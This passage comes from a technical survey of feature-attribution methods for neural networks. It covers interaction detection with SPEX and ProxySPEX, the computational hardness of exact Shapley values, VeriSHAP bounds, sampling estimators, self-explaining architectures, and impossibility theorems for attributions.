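| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | not feasible |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 | not feasible |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |

SHAP's $R^2$ can be negative even when the Shapley values are calculated correctly, as the example with ten features showed. Shapley values have to sum to the full output, while $R^2$ is measured on texts with about half the words missing. LIME does not have this constraint, so the gap between SPEX and LIME is the fairest measure of what interactions add. For the longest reviews, this gap is 0.12. In question answering with Llama-3.2-3B, with the sentences of Wikipedia articles as features, SPEX reached an $R^2$ between 0.57 and 0.87, and LIME between 0.38 and 0.53. For texts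 of 32 to 63 sentences, a regression on single features and pairs did slightly better than SPEX, with 0.59 against 0.57.

SPEX described the longest reviews with an average of 82 coefficients. The model may use more interactions than this, because the fixed number of bins limits how many coefficients the algorithm can separate, and 29% of the variation remained unexplained. Random masking also produces texts that nobody would write, so a high $R^2$ may partly reflect the model's behavior on such texts.

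Some interactions are easy to recognise, such as the double negative in "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds their joint effect. Kang and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found a harmful interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

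Tens of thousands of queries take a lot of compute on a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a set comes with large coefficients for its subsets. The method fits boosted decision trees, which learn hierarchical patterns well, to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. The trees' Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly, and about 200 of them are enough to preserve the trees' $R^2$.

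ProxySPEX uses $\alpha\, d \log_2 d$ queries, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8 in the experiments. For 256 words, this is 4,096 to 16,384 queries, compared with 35,328 for SPEX. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches the $R^2$ of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and that its $R^2$ is roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of the best linear regression. The inputs had 60 to 512 features.

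Butler and colleagues checked the hierarchy on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. When they removed one feature from a set with a large Fourier coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. This hierarchy is useful for computation. The trees performed poorly on artificial functions generated from isolated coefficients of order five, without the subsets. But the hierarchy does not show that a model builds complex interactions out of simpler ones, because part of the pattern comes from the Fourier transform itself. For example, the network $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ has only one dividend, with no smaller interactions, yet it has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of its features.

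Work in 2026 has mostly refined the conversion from trees to indices. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes the desired index directly from the trees. ProxySPEX first discards the smallest coefficients, keeping enough to cover 95% of the total squared size of all coefficients. Discarding them causes an error that ProxySHAP avoids. Keeping more coefficients brings ProxySPEX's results closer to ProxySHAP's but makes ProxySPEX much slower. ProxySPEX can also refit the remaining coefficients to the language model's outputs, which can correct their sizes but cannot add interactions that the trees missed.

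Both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder for people to interpret than single scores. In the question-answering task, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX recovered more of the passages that people had marked as necessary for the answer than the other interaction indices did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators had marked only a set of passages, not the interactions between them. Agreement with their marks can confirm that SPEX found the right passages, but not that it combined them correctly.

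## Can exact Shapley values be computed for a neural network?

Shapley's formula for one feature sums over all $2^{d-1}$ coalitions of the other features. For a network with few features, one can evaluate every coalition. With 25 features there are about 34 million coalitions. If the value function is a marginal expectation over 100 background examples, each coalition takes 100 runs of the network, so the full computation takes 3.4 billion runs. With 60 features there are more than $10^{18}$ coalitions, and a computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need about 36,500 years.

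For some models, exact Shapley values can be computed without evaluating every term in the sum. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so computing that contribution once gives its Shapley value. Complexity theorists have worked out which other models allow such shortcuts, and neural networks in general almost certainly do not.

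### Shapley values and expected outputs

An algorithm counts as efficient in this theory if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked efficiently, such as whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many assignments make the formula true. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and few researchers expect one to exist. Hardness concerns the worst case in a class of models, so exact Shapley values may still be easy to compute for a particular network.

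Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that for independent, discrete features, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows from completeness, because the attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, and subtracting that sum from $f(x)$ gives $\mathbb{E}[f]$.

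For the other direction, suppose that all features are binary and that feature $j$ takes its explained value with probability $p_j$. Let $V_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of size $k$. For any $z > 0$, raise every $p_j$ to $(p_j + z)/(1 + z)$ and write $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ for the new expected output. Then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} z^k\, V_k = (1+z)^d\; \mathbb{E}_z[f].$$

Computing the right-hand side for $d+1$ values of $z$ gives $d+1$ linear equations, which determine all the $V_k$. The weights in Shapley's formula depend only on the size of a coalition, so the formula can be computed from these sums alone. To get the Shapley value of feature $i$, one does the calculation twice on the remaining features, first with $i$ fixed at its explained value and then at its other value.

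If each feature of the small network is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the right-hand side is $\tfrac34 + \tfrac52 z + 2z^2$. The constant term is the average output, $3/4$. The coefficient of $z$ is the sum of the values of the two single-feature coalitions, $3/2$ and $1$, and the coefficient of $z^2$ is the value of the full coalition, $2$. The Shapley values are $(7/8,\, 3/8)$.

The theorem reduces the problem of computing Shapley values to that of computing a model's expected output. This is easy for a decision tree. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the expected output is the sum of each leaf's value times its probability. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proved that Shapley values are also tractable for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, again with independent features. In such a circuit, the inputs to an AND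 gate depend on separate features, so their probabilities multiply. The inputs to an OR gate are never true at the same time, so their probabilities add. A single pass through the circuit therefore gives the expected output.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the model's expected output is #P-hard to compute even if all binary inputs are equally likely. The result extends to sigmoid networks because each of their units is a logistic regression. It applies to the predicted probability, but the logit of a logistic regression is linear, so its Shapley values take one multiplication per feature.

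Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for a single ReLU unit. Let $E(b)$ be the expected value of $\max(0,\, w \cdot x - b)$ with whole-number weights and $d$ uniformly random binary inputs. Then $E(b-1) - 2E(b) + E(b+1)$ is the probability that $w \cdot x$ equals exactly $b$. Multiplying by $2^d$ gives the number of subsets of the weights that sum to $b$, and counting those subsets is #P-hard. The difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small, one can count the subsets efficiently by adding the weights one at a time and keeping a table of how many subsets reach each total.

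### Model class and value function

Van den Broeck and colleagues found that correlated features make exact Shapley values much harder to compute with the conditional value function. If the probabilities come from a dataset, the problem is #P-hard even for a model that just returns one of its features. An early algorithm for decision trees, which was meant to compute conditional values, therefore cannot be made both exact and efficient.

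The marginal value function avoids this problem. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues systematically compared the value functions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false, and a dash marks cases the theorems do not cover. The second column covers both marginal and conditional values, which are equal when features are independent.

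| Model | Fixed baseline | Independent features | Dataset, marginal | Dataset, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid networks | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Tensor trains | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Binarized networks of fixed width | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | – |
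| Binarized networks of fixed depth | – | Hard | Hard | – |

The first two rows differ because of additivity. If an ensemble adds the scores of its trees, one can explain each tree separately and add the results. This does not work for a majority vote, which is not a sum. For the models in the first row, Marzouk and colleagues extend the polynomial-time result for marginal values from datasets to hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state links the features.

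Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even with a fixed baseline, which involves no probabilities. The proof for sigmoid networks uses weighted voting. With votes of 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 8, the third voter can never change the result, but with a quota of 9 that voter can. Deciding whether a voter can ever change the result is hard when there are many voters. Marzouk and colleagues build a network that simulates the vote, so that a feature's Shapley value exceeds a known threshold exactly when the corresponding voter can change the result. It can therefore be hard even to decide whether one attribution exceeds a threshold. They prove a similar result for recurrent ReLU networks, which read their input one symbol at a time.

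### Width and depth

The last three rows of the table come from work on tensor networks, which physicists developed to store very large tables of numbers as connected collections of small arrays. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, proved that marginal Shapley values are #P-hard for tensor networks in general but tractable for tensor trains, in which the arrays form a chain. A tensor train computes its output as a product of matrices, one per feature:

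$$f(x_1, \dots, x_d) = G_1(x_1)\, G_2(x_2) \cdots G_d(x_d).$$

On inputs of 0 and 1, the small network's output equals $x_1 (1 + x_2)$, so it has this form with single numbers as matrices. To sum over coalitions, we can write each factor as the sum of a term for when its feature is absent and a term for when it is present, and multiply the present term by $t$. The two terms are 0 and $t$ for $x_1$, and 1 and $2t$ for $x_2$. In the product $(0 + t)(1 + 2t) = t + 2t^2$, the coefficient of $t^k$ is the total value of the coalitions of size $k$, which is 1 for size one and 2 for size two. With $d$ features, we multiply $d$ short factors instead of evaluating the network $2^d$ times. Many processors can multiply different parts of the chain at the same time, which reduces the running time to a power of $\log d$.

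Marzouk and colleagues then translate binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all $-1$ or $+1$, into tensor trains. The translation takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial, where $W$ is the width of the network and $R$ measures how many inputs a unit needs before it switches on. Depth affects only the polynomial, so computing exact Shapley values is tractable for narrow networks of any depth. It can be hard for a wide network even with a single hidden layer.

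This result shows what causes the difficulty, but it does not yet give a practical method for ordinary networks. With $R = 10$, the factor contributed by the width grows from 1,000 at width 3 to $10^{64}$ at width 64.

### Bounding instead of enumerating

Boetius and colleagues take a different approach with their algorithm VeriSHAP, which works on ordinary networks and can skip coalitions if the network treats large groups of them alike. Its main tool comes from neural network verification, a field that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. For feature $i$, the algorithm has four steps:

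1. Partition the coalitions without $i$ into parts. At first, there is one part that contains all of them.
2. Bound the marginal contribution of $i$ within each part. Undecided features may take any mixture of their present and absent values, and the algorithm passes the resulting ranges through the network layer by layer.
3. Multiply each part's lower and upper bounds by the part's weight and add up the results. The Shapley value must lie between the two sums.
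4. Choose the part that contributes most to the gap between the sums, split it into the coalitions with and without some undecided feature, and return to step 2.

If a part fixes $r$ features as present and $s - r$ as absent, its weight is

$$\Lambda = \frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}.$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the $r$ features come before $i$ and the $s - r$ features come after it. The algorithm can therefore weight a part without listing its coalitions.

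When the algorithm explains $x_1$ on the small network with a baseline of zeros, only $x_2$ is undecided. The output lies between 1 and 2 when $x_1$ is present, and it is 0 when $x_1$ is absent because $x_2 - 1$ is never positive. The contribution of $x_1$ is therefore between 1 and 2. There is only one part so far, with weight 1, so the Shapley value has the same bounds. Splitting on $x_2$ gives two parts, each with one coalition and weight $1/2$. Their contributions are 1 and 2, so the lower and upper sums both equal $3/2$.

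Simple interval arithmetic does worse on $x_2$. The output is between 0 and 2 with $x_2$ present and between 0 and 1 without it, so subtraction gives a range from $-1$ to 2. The true contributions are 0 and 1. The range is too wide because the subtraction ignores that $x_1$ has the same value in both runs. VeriSHAP usually reduces such errors by carrying linear functions through the network instead of plain intervals. It also discards parts whose two bounds agree, and it can bound the Shapley values of all features from one shared partition.

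In the worst case, the algorithm ends up with one coalition per part, so the hardness results still apply. Boetius and colleagues state that it can stop early once the marginal contribution is linear within every part. This condition is slightly too weak, because the contribution of $x_1$ in the small network is $1 + x_2$, which is linear but still requires a split. The contribution has to be constant within each part, which happens, for example, when the network stays in the same linear region whether or not feature $i$ is present.

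### How far exact computation reaches

Boetius and colleagues trained networks on tabular datasets from a public repository and explained ten inputs for each, using 100 background examples and one 48-gigabyte GPU. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means every bound differed from the midpoint by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

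| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
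| Steel plates | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Enumeration failed in the comparison with VeriSHAP because the software ran out of memory. The networks are so small that, for the automobile data, running the network on all coalitions and background examples takes about six trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. A program that processed the coalitions in batches to save memory might well beat VeriSHAP up to 25 features.

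No such program could handle the sonar data, or the 64 image blocks in another experiment, which have $2^{64}$ coalitions. In that experiment, a small convolutional network classified handwritten digits, and VeriSHAP found the exact values for one image in 34 seconds because the output was constant over many coalitions. The baseline was a black image, and the background of these digits is also black, so hiding many of the blocks probably changed nothing.

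The number of features predicts running time poorly. VeriSHAP found tight bounds for the 60 features of the sonar data in 13 seconds, but failed on three other datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features. The width of the first bounds predicts the amount of work much better. The activation function also affects running time. On the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network of the same size. When Boetius and colleagues enlarged the hidden layer from one unit to 32,768, running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of these networks classified every mushroom correctly, so the larger ones may have computed much the same function as the smaller ones.

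### Estimates with guarantees

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. Each order gives one contribution for every feature. Castro, Gómez and Tejada published a version of this method in 2009.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, gives the number of orders needed. If each feature's contributions lie in a range of width $B$, then

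$$m \ge \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

orders are enough for all $d$ estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 100 features, $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 415 orders, or about 41,000 evaluations. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten multiplies the cost by 100.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the guarantee concerns absolute error. If a feature matters in only one coalition out of billions, sampling will almost certainly return 0, which is accurate in absolute terms but misses the feature entirely. An efficient guarantee on relative error is impossible in general under standard assumptions, and Arenas and colleagues prove results of this kind. A construction that Marzouk and colleagues use for voting trees shows why. Take a model that outputs 1 if a logical formula is true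 and an extra feature is present, and 0 otherwise. With an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, the extra feature's Shapley value is positive exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. An estimate with a small relative error would distinguish zero from any positive number, so computing one would solve an NP-hard problem.

KernelSHAP instead uses a regression, which looks for numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ and minimise

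$$\sum_{0 < |S| < d} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\;\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The regression's solution is the exact Shapley values if every coalition is included, and an estimate if only a sample is. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which coalitions are sampled. They are usually drawn with probability proportional to their weights in the regression. With ten features, about 20% of the sampled coalitions then contain one feature, 20% contain nine, and only 7% contain five.

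Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead sample coalitions by leverage, which measures how strongly a data point can influence a fitted regression. In this regression, each coalition $S$ is a data point with leverage $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, so the coalitions of each size from 1 to $d-1$ have the same total leverage. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, each size gets 11% of the draws, so the middle sizes are drawn more often than in KernelSHAP.

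The general theory of leverage scores supplies the guarantee. With a number of evaluations proportional to $d \log d + d/\varepsilon$, the weighted squared error of the fit is, with high probability, at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the smallest possible error $E$. For this regression, the excess error equals $\frac{d-1}{d}$ times the squared distance between the estimated and true values, so

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d-1}\,E.$$

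The bound is strong if the network is nearly additive, because $E$ is then close to zero, but weak if interactions dominate. In the earlier example, where any one of ten features is enough to produce the score, $E$ is about 1.7. To guarantee an error of at most 10% of the length of $\phi$, the term $d/\varepsilon$ alone has to be about 19,000, whereas evaluating every coalition takes only 1,024 runs.

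Boetius and colleagues used exact values from VeriSHAP to test these estimators directly on networks. Leverage sampling had a lower mean squared error than KernelSHAP, as earlier tests with fewer features had suggested. TreeMSR, a newer estimator that uses fitted decision trees to reduce sampling error, did well on some datasets and badly on others. On the three largest datasets with exact values, neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR matched VeriSHAP's accuracy before running out of memory. But a single KernelSHAP run with the largest possible sample took only one to four seconds, so sampling remains the better choice when some error is tolerable.

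### Networks built to give their own values

A developer can choose an architecture before training that makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, build networks called ShapNets from small modules that each read at most four features. A module can be an arbitrarily complex function of its features, and it computes their Shapley values by enumeration, which takes at most 16 evaluations. A Shallow ShapNet adds up the modules' outputs, so by additivity, a feature's exact Shapley value for the whole network is the sum of its Shapley values in the modules.

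The drawback is that no interaction can involve more features than a single module takes as input. For example, modules that take two features each cannot reproduce $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, whose only nonzero dividend is for the set of all three features.

Deep ShapNets remove this limit by feeding the Shapley values from one layer into the modules of the next, but the results are no longer exact. Wang and colleagues prove only that the explanations satisfy completeness and give zero to missing features. Suppose the first layer is our small network, which passes on the Shapley values $(3/2,\, 1/2)$, and the second computes $\max(0,\, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ from them. The second layer's Shapley values are $(3/4,\, 1/4)$. But the two layers together output 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the correct values are $(1/2,\, 1/2)$.

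*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses dividends instead. Each hidden unit depends on a set of features and outputs zero if any of them is absent, so its only dividend belongs to that set. The network's output is a weighted sum of all hidden units, including those in early layers. After a single run of the network, dividing each unit's weighted output equally among the features in its set and adding up each feature's shares gives the exact Shapley values. On inputs of 0 and 1, two units can reproduce the small network. One depends on $x_1$ and the other on both features. Each outputs 1 at $(1,1)$, so the Shapley values there are $(1 + 1/2,\; 1/2)$.

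HarsanyiNet enforces this behavior by setting each unit to zero if any of the units feeding it is zero. Training determines which units feed which, so nobody has to fix the sets or their sizes in advance. Chen, Lou and colleagues report that HarsanyiNet performs significantly better than ShapNets, which Wang and colleagues describe as comparable in performance to other deep models.

HarsanyiNet limits the number of interactions rather than their size. Each hidden unit contributes to only one dividend, so a network with $M$ hidden units has at most $M$ non-zero dividends. The ten-feature score above has 1,023 non-zero dividends, so HarsanyiNet needs at least 1,023 hidden units to compute it, whereas an ordinary ReLU network can compute it from binary inputs with two. Both designs also build the baseline into the network, and neither can be used to explain an existing network.

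## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Even an exactly computed Shapley value may not answer a user's question. Four theorems describe limits of this kind, each showing that, for at least some models, an explanation cannot have certain desirable properties all at once. The user then has to give up one of those properties or ask for a different kind of explanation.

### Questions about nearby inputs

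Two models with a single feature can have the same attribution but opposite local behavior. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second, $g$, rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1/2$, then falls in a straight line to 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, completeness alone gives the feature an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$ in both models, because both outputs go from 0 to 1. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $1$ for $f$ and $-2$ for $g$. A user who wants to increase the output slightly should therefore raise the feature in the first model and lower it in the second, and can't determine which to do from the attribution alone.

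Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method if the class of possible models is rich enough. They treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. There are two candidate behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, such as rising and falling. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ be the sets of models with each behaviour. A test $h$ takes the attribution $\phi(f)$ and returns the probability that the user decides for $g^{(1)}$. Its quality depends on two numbers:

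$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\phi(f)).$$

By the theorem, the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour and the lowest over all models with the second add up to at most 1. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, since $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$.

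The theorem has three assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature must get the attribution it would get in its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function meet both conditions.
- The baseline lies outside the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. If the method averages over several baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
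- The class contains every model that has the behaviour in question inside the interval and is piecewise linear outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy this if the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

The proof builds a model that depends only on feature $j$. Inside the interval the model equals $g^{(0)}$, and outside it continues as a straight line with an adjustable slope. By completeness, the attribution is the output at $x_j$ minus the average output over the baselines. Changing the slope changes this average without changing the model inside the interval, so the slope can be chosen to give any attribution. The same construction for $g^{(1)}$, with its slope chosen to match, gives a second model that has the same attribution but differs in the behaviour the user is asking about.

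The small network's integrated gradients, $(4/3,\, 2/3)$, illustrate this for two features. The function $g(x_1) + \tfrac23 x_2$ has the same integrated gradients at $(1,1)$ if $g$ rises from 0 to 2 at $x_1 = 1/2$ and then falls to $4/3$ at $x_1 = 1$, but a small increase in $x_1$ lowers this function's output.

The theorem is about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, but later papers sometimes misstate it. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, cite it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. A contradiction does arise if one attribution must satisfy completeness for every baseline at once, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau note, because its sum cannot equal $f(x) - f(x')$ for every $x'$ unless the model is constant.

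The result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues in one respect, because it applies to the neighbourhood the user asks about and not just to some neighbourhood. But it covers the worst case over a class of models, so it does not imply that the attributions of a particular trained network are misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models $a x^n - x$, with $n \geq 2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$ the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. Their proof omits the mean of the baseline distribution, so it works only if that mean is zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.9, which meets their stated conditions, the signs differ less than 1% of the time. This baseline is close to the input, so the attribution mostly reflects the model's behaviour near the input.

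### Testing the theorem, and asking the model instead

In their 2022 experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They checked whether attributions predicted if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method performed about as well as guessing on images.

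Part of this failure probably comes from how the test used the attributions. For a linear model with weight $w_j$, SHAP and integrated gradients give $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, where $x'_j$ is the feature's baseline or its average over the data. When $x_j$ is below $x'_j$, the attribution has the opposite sign to $w_j$. The test for raising or lowering a feature used the attribution without dividing by $x_j - x'_j$, so it could fail even on a linear model. This would also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its mean, since $x_j - x'_j$ is then never negative. The experiment is good evidence against taking a positive attribution to mean that the feature should be raised, an interpretation Bilodeau and colleagues found in published work. It is weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information.

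They also criticise a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because its proof requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or does not. The inference is still unsafe, because positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel.

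A user can avoid the theorem by giving up any of its assumptions. If the model is known to be linear, dividing feature $j$'s attribution by $x_j - x'_j$ recovers its weight. A user who gives up completeness can use the gradient, which describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. How small they must be depends on the model, because a network can be flat at the input and bend just beyond it, although Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as if one neighbourhood size worked for all models.

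Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating the model at nearby inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from an attribution. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark. The auditor varies each pixel by up to 0.05 and has to distinguish no response from one of at least 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random evaluations would detect such a response with over 90% probability, assuming the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel.

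This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes the region around the largest response lies entirely inside the box of sampled inputs. If the largest response is at a corner of the box, only one part in $2^{10}$ of that region is inside, and the auditor may need about 22 million evaluations. A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values per pixel, every input in the box is within 0.0084 of a grid point, so a response of 0.01 must be visible at one of the $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ grid points. A single feature needs only three evaluations, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

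### The same attribution throughout a linear region

The small network computes $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ at every input near $(1,1)$, so one might expect the same explanation for all of these inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property weak dependence on the input, meaning that within one linear region, the attribution may depend only on that region's weights and bias. The plain gradient has this property.

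Completeness rules out an attribution that is constant in a region, unless the weights there are all zero. The sum of a constant attribution is also constant, but completeness requires the sum to change with the output, which changes as the input moves.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a more general result, which requires only that some fixed rule, not necessarily addition, can recover the output from the attribution and the input. They prove this by counting parameters. A linear function of $d$ features has $d$ weights and a bias, so $d + 1$ numbers determine it, but an attribution contains only $d$. Two different linear functions must therefore share an attribution, and no rule can return the correct output for both throughout the region. For example, the gradient $(2, 1)$ and the input $(1, 1)$ give $2 + 1 = 3$, but we can't calculate the output, 2, without also knowing that the bias is $-1$.

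The argument requires the attribution to change continuously with the weights and bias. Otherwise, one could encode the bias in the decimal places of a weight. Networks without biases are an exception, because the gradient and the input determine their output. Even for these networks, ordinary completeness conflicts with weak dependence, because the attributions themselves must sum to the required total.

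Srinivas and Fleuret use an example with a jump in its output, which no ReLU network can reproduce, but the following network gives the same numbers:

$$x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - 2\max(0,\, x_2 - 1).$$

If both features are above 1, this equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is always three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions from integrated gradients nevertheless change their order:

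| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The Shapley values equal the integrated gradients because the network is a sum of single-feature functions. Only a user interested in sensitivity has reason to find the last column counterintuitive, as Srinivas and Fleuret do. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, $x_2$ has contributed more of the change from the baseline, since the output was more sensitive to $x_2$ along most of the path.

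A user who needs sensitivities can give up completeness, and a user who needs contributions can give up weak dependence. To keep both, one has to give up the restriction to one number per feature. The remedy of Srinivas and Fleuret, full-gradients, lists the gradient together with a term for every bias in the network, namely the bias multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it. For a ReLU network,

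$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b,$$

where $b$ is the list of biases. For the small network, the full-gradients are $(2, 1)$ for the features and $-1$ for the bias. They are constant in the region and give the output $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ exactly. But the user now has to interpret terms for hidden units, and networks that compute the same function can divide the total bias term differently among their units.

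For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine these terms into a heatmap called FullGrad, which is again an ordinary attribution and loses the guarantee. In their 2019 tests, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the other methods they tried. But the heatmap ignores the signs of the terms, and it did poorly at finding which pixels to delete to turn an 8 into a 3.

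### Advice that changes smoothly

A person rejected by a bank's model may want to know what to change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study whether an attribution can provide such advice, which researchers call recourse. They assume a person can move their input by a distance of at most $\delta$. A utility function measures how much the person gains from the change in output, and the person is satisfied if the gain reaches a threshold $\tau$.

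An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points from the input towards a satisfactory input whenever one is within reach. Its length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, any of them will do. An attribution is robust if it changes continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for every choice of $\delta$, $\tau$ and nontrivial utility, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties. A utility is trivial, for example, if leaving the input unchanged is always satisfactory.

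They illustrate the proof with $f(x) = x^2$ and a user who wants to increase the output by $\tau$. Let $\tau = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$:

1. Moving left by 1 changes the output by $(x-1)^2 - x^2 = 1 - 2x$, which is enough if $x \le 1/4$.
2. Moving right by 1 changes it by $1 + 2x$, which is enough if $x \ge -1/4$.
3. Below $-1/4$ only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above $1/4$ it must be positive.
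4. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But zero points nowhere, and recourse is available at every input in between.

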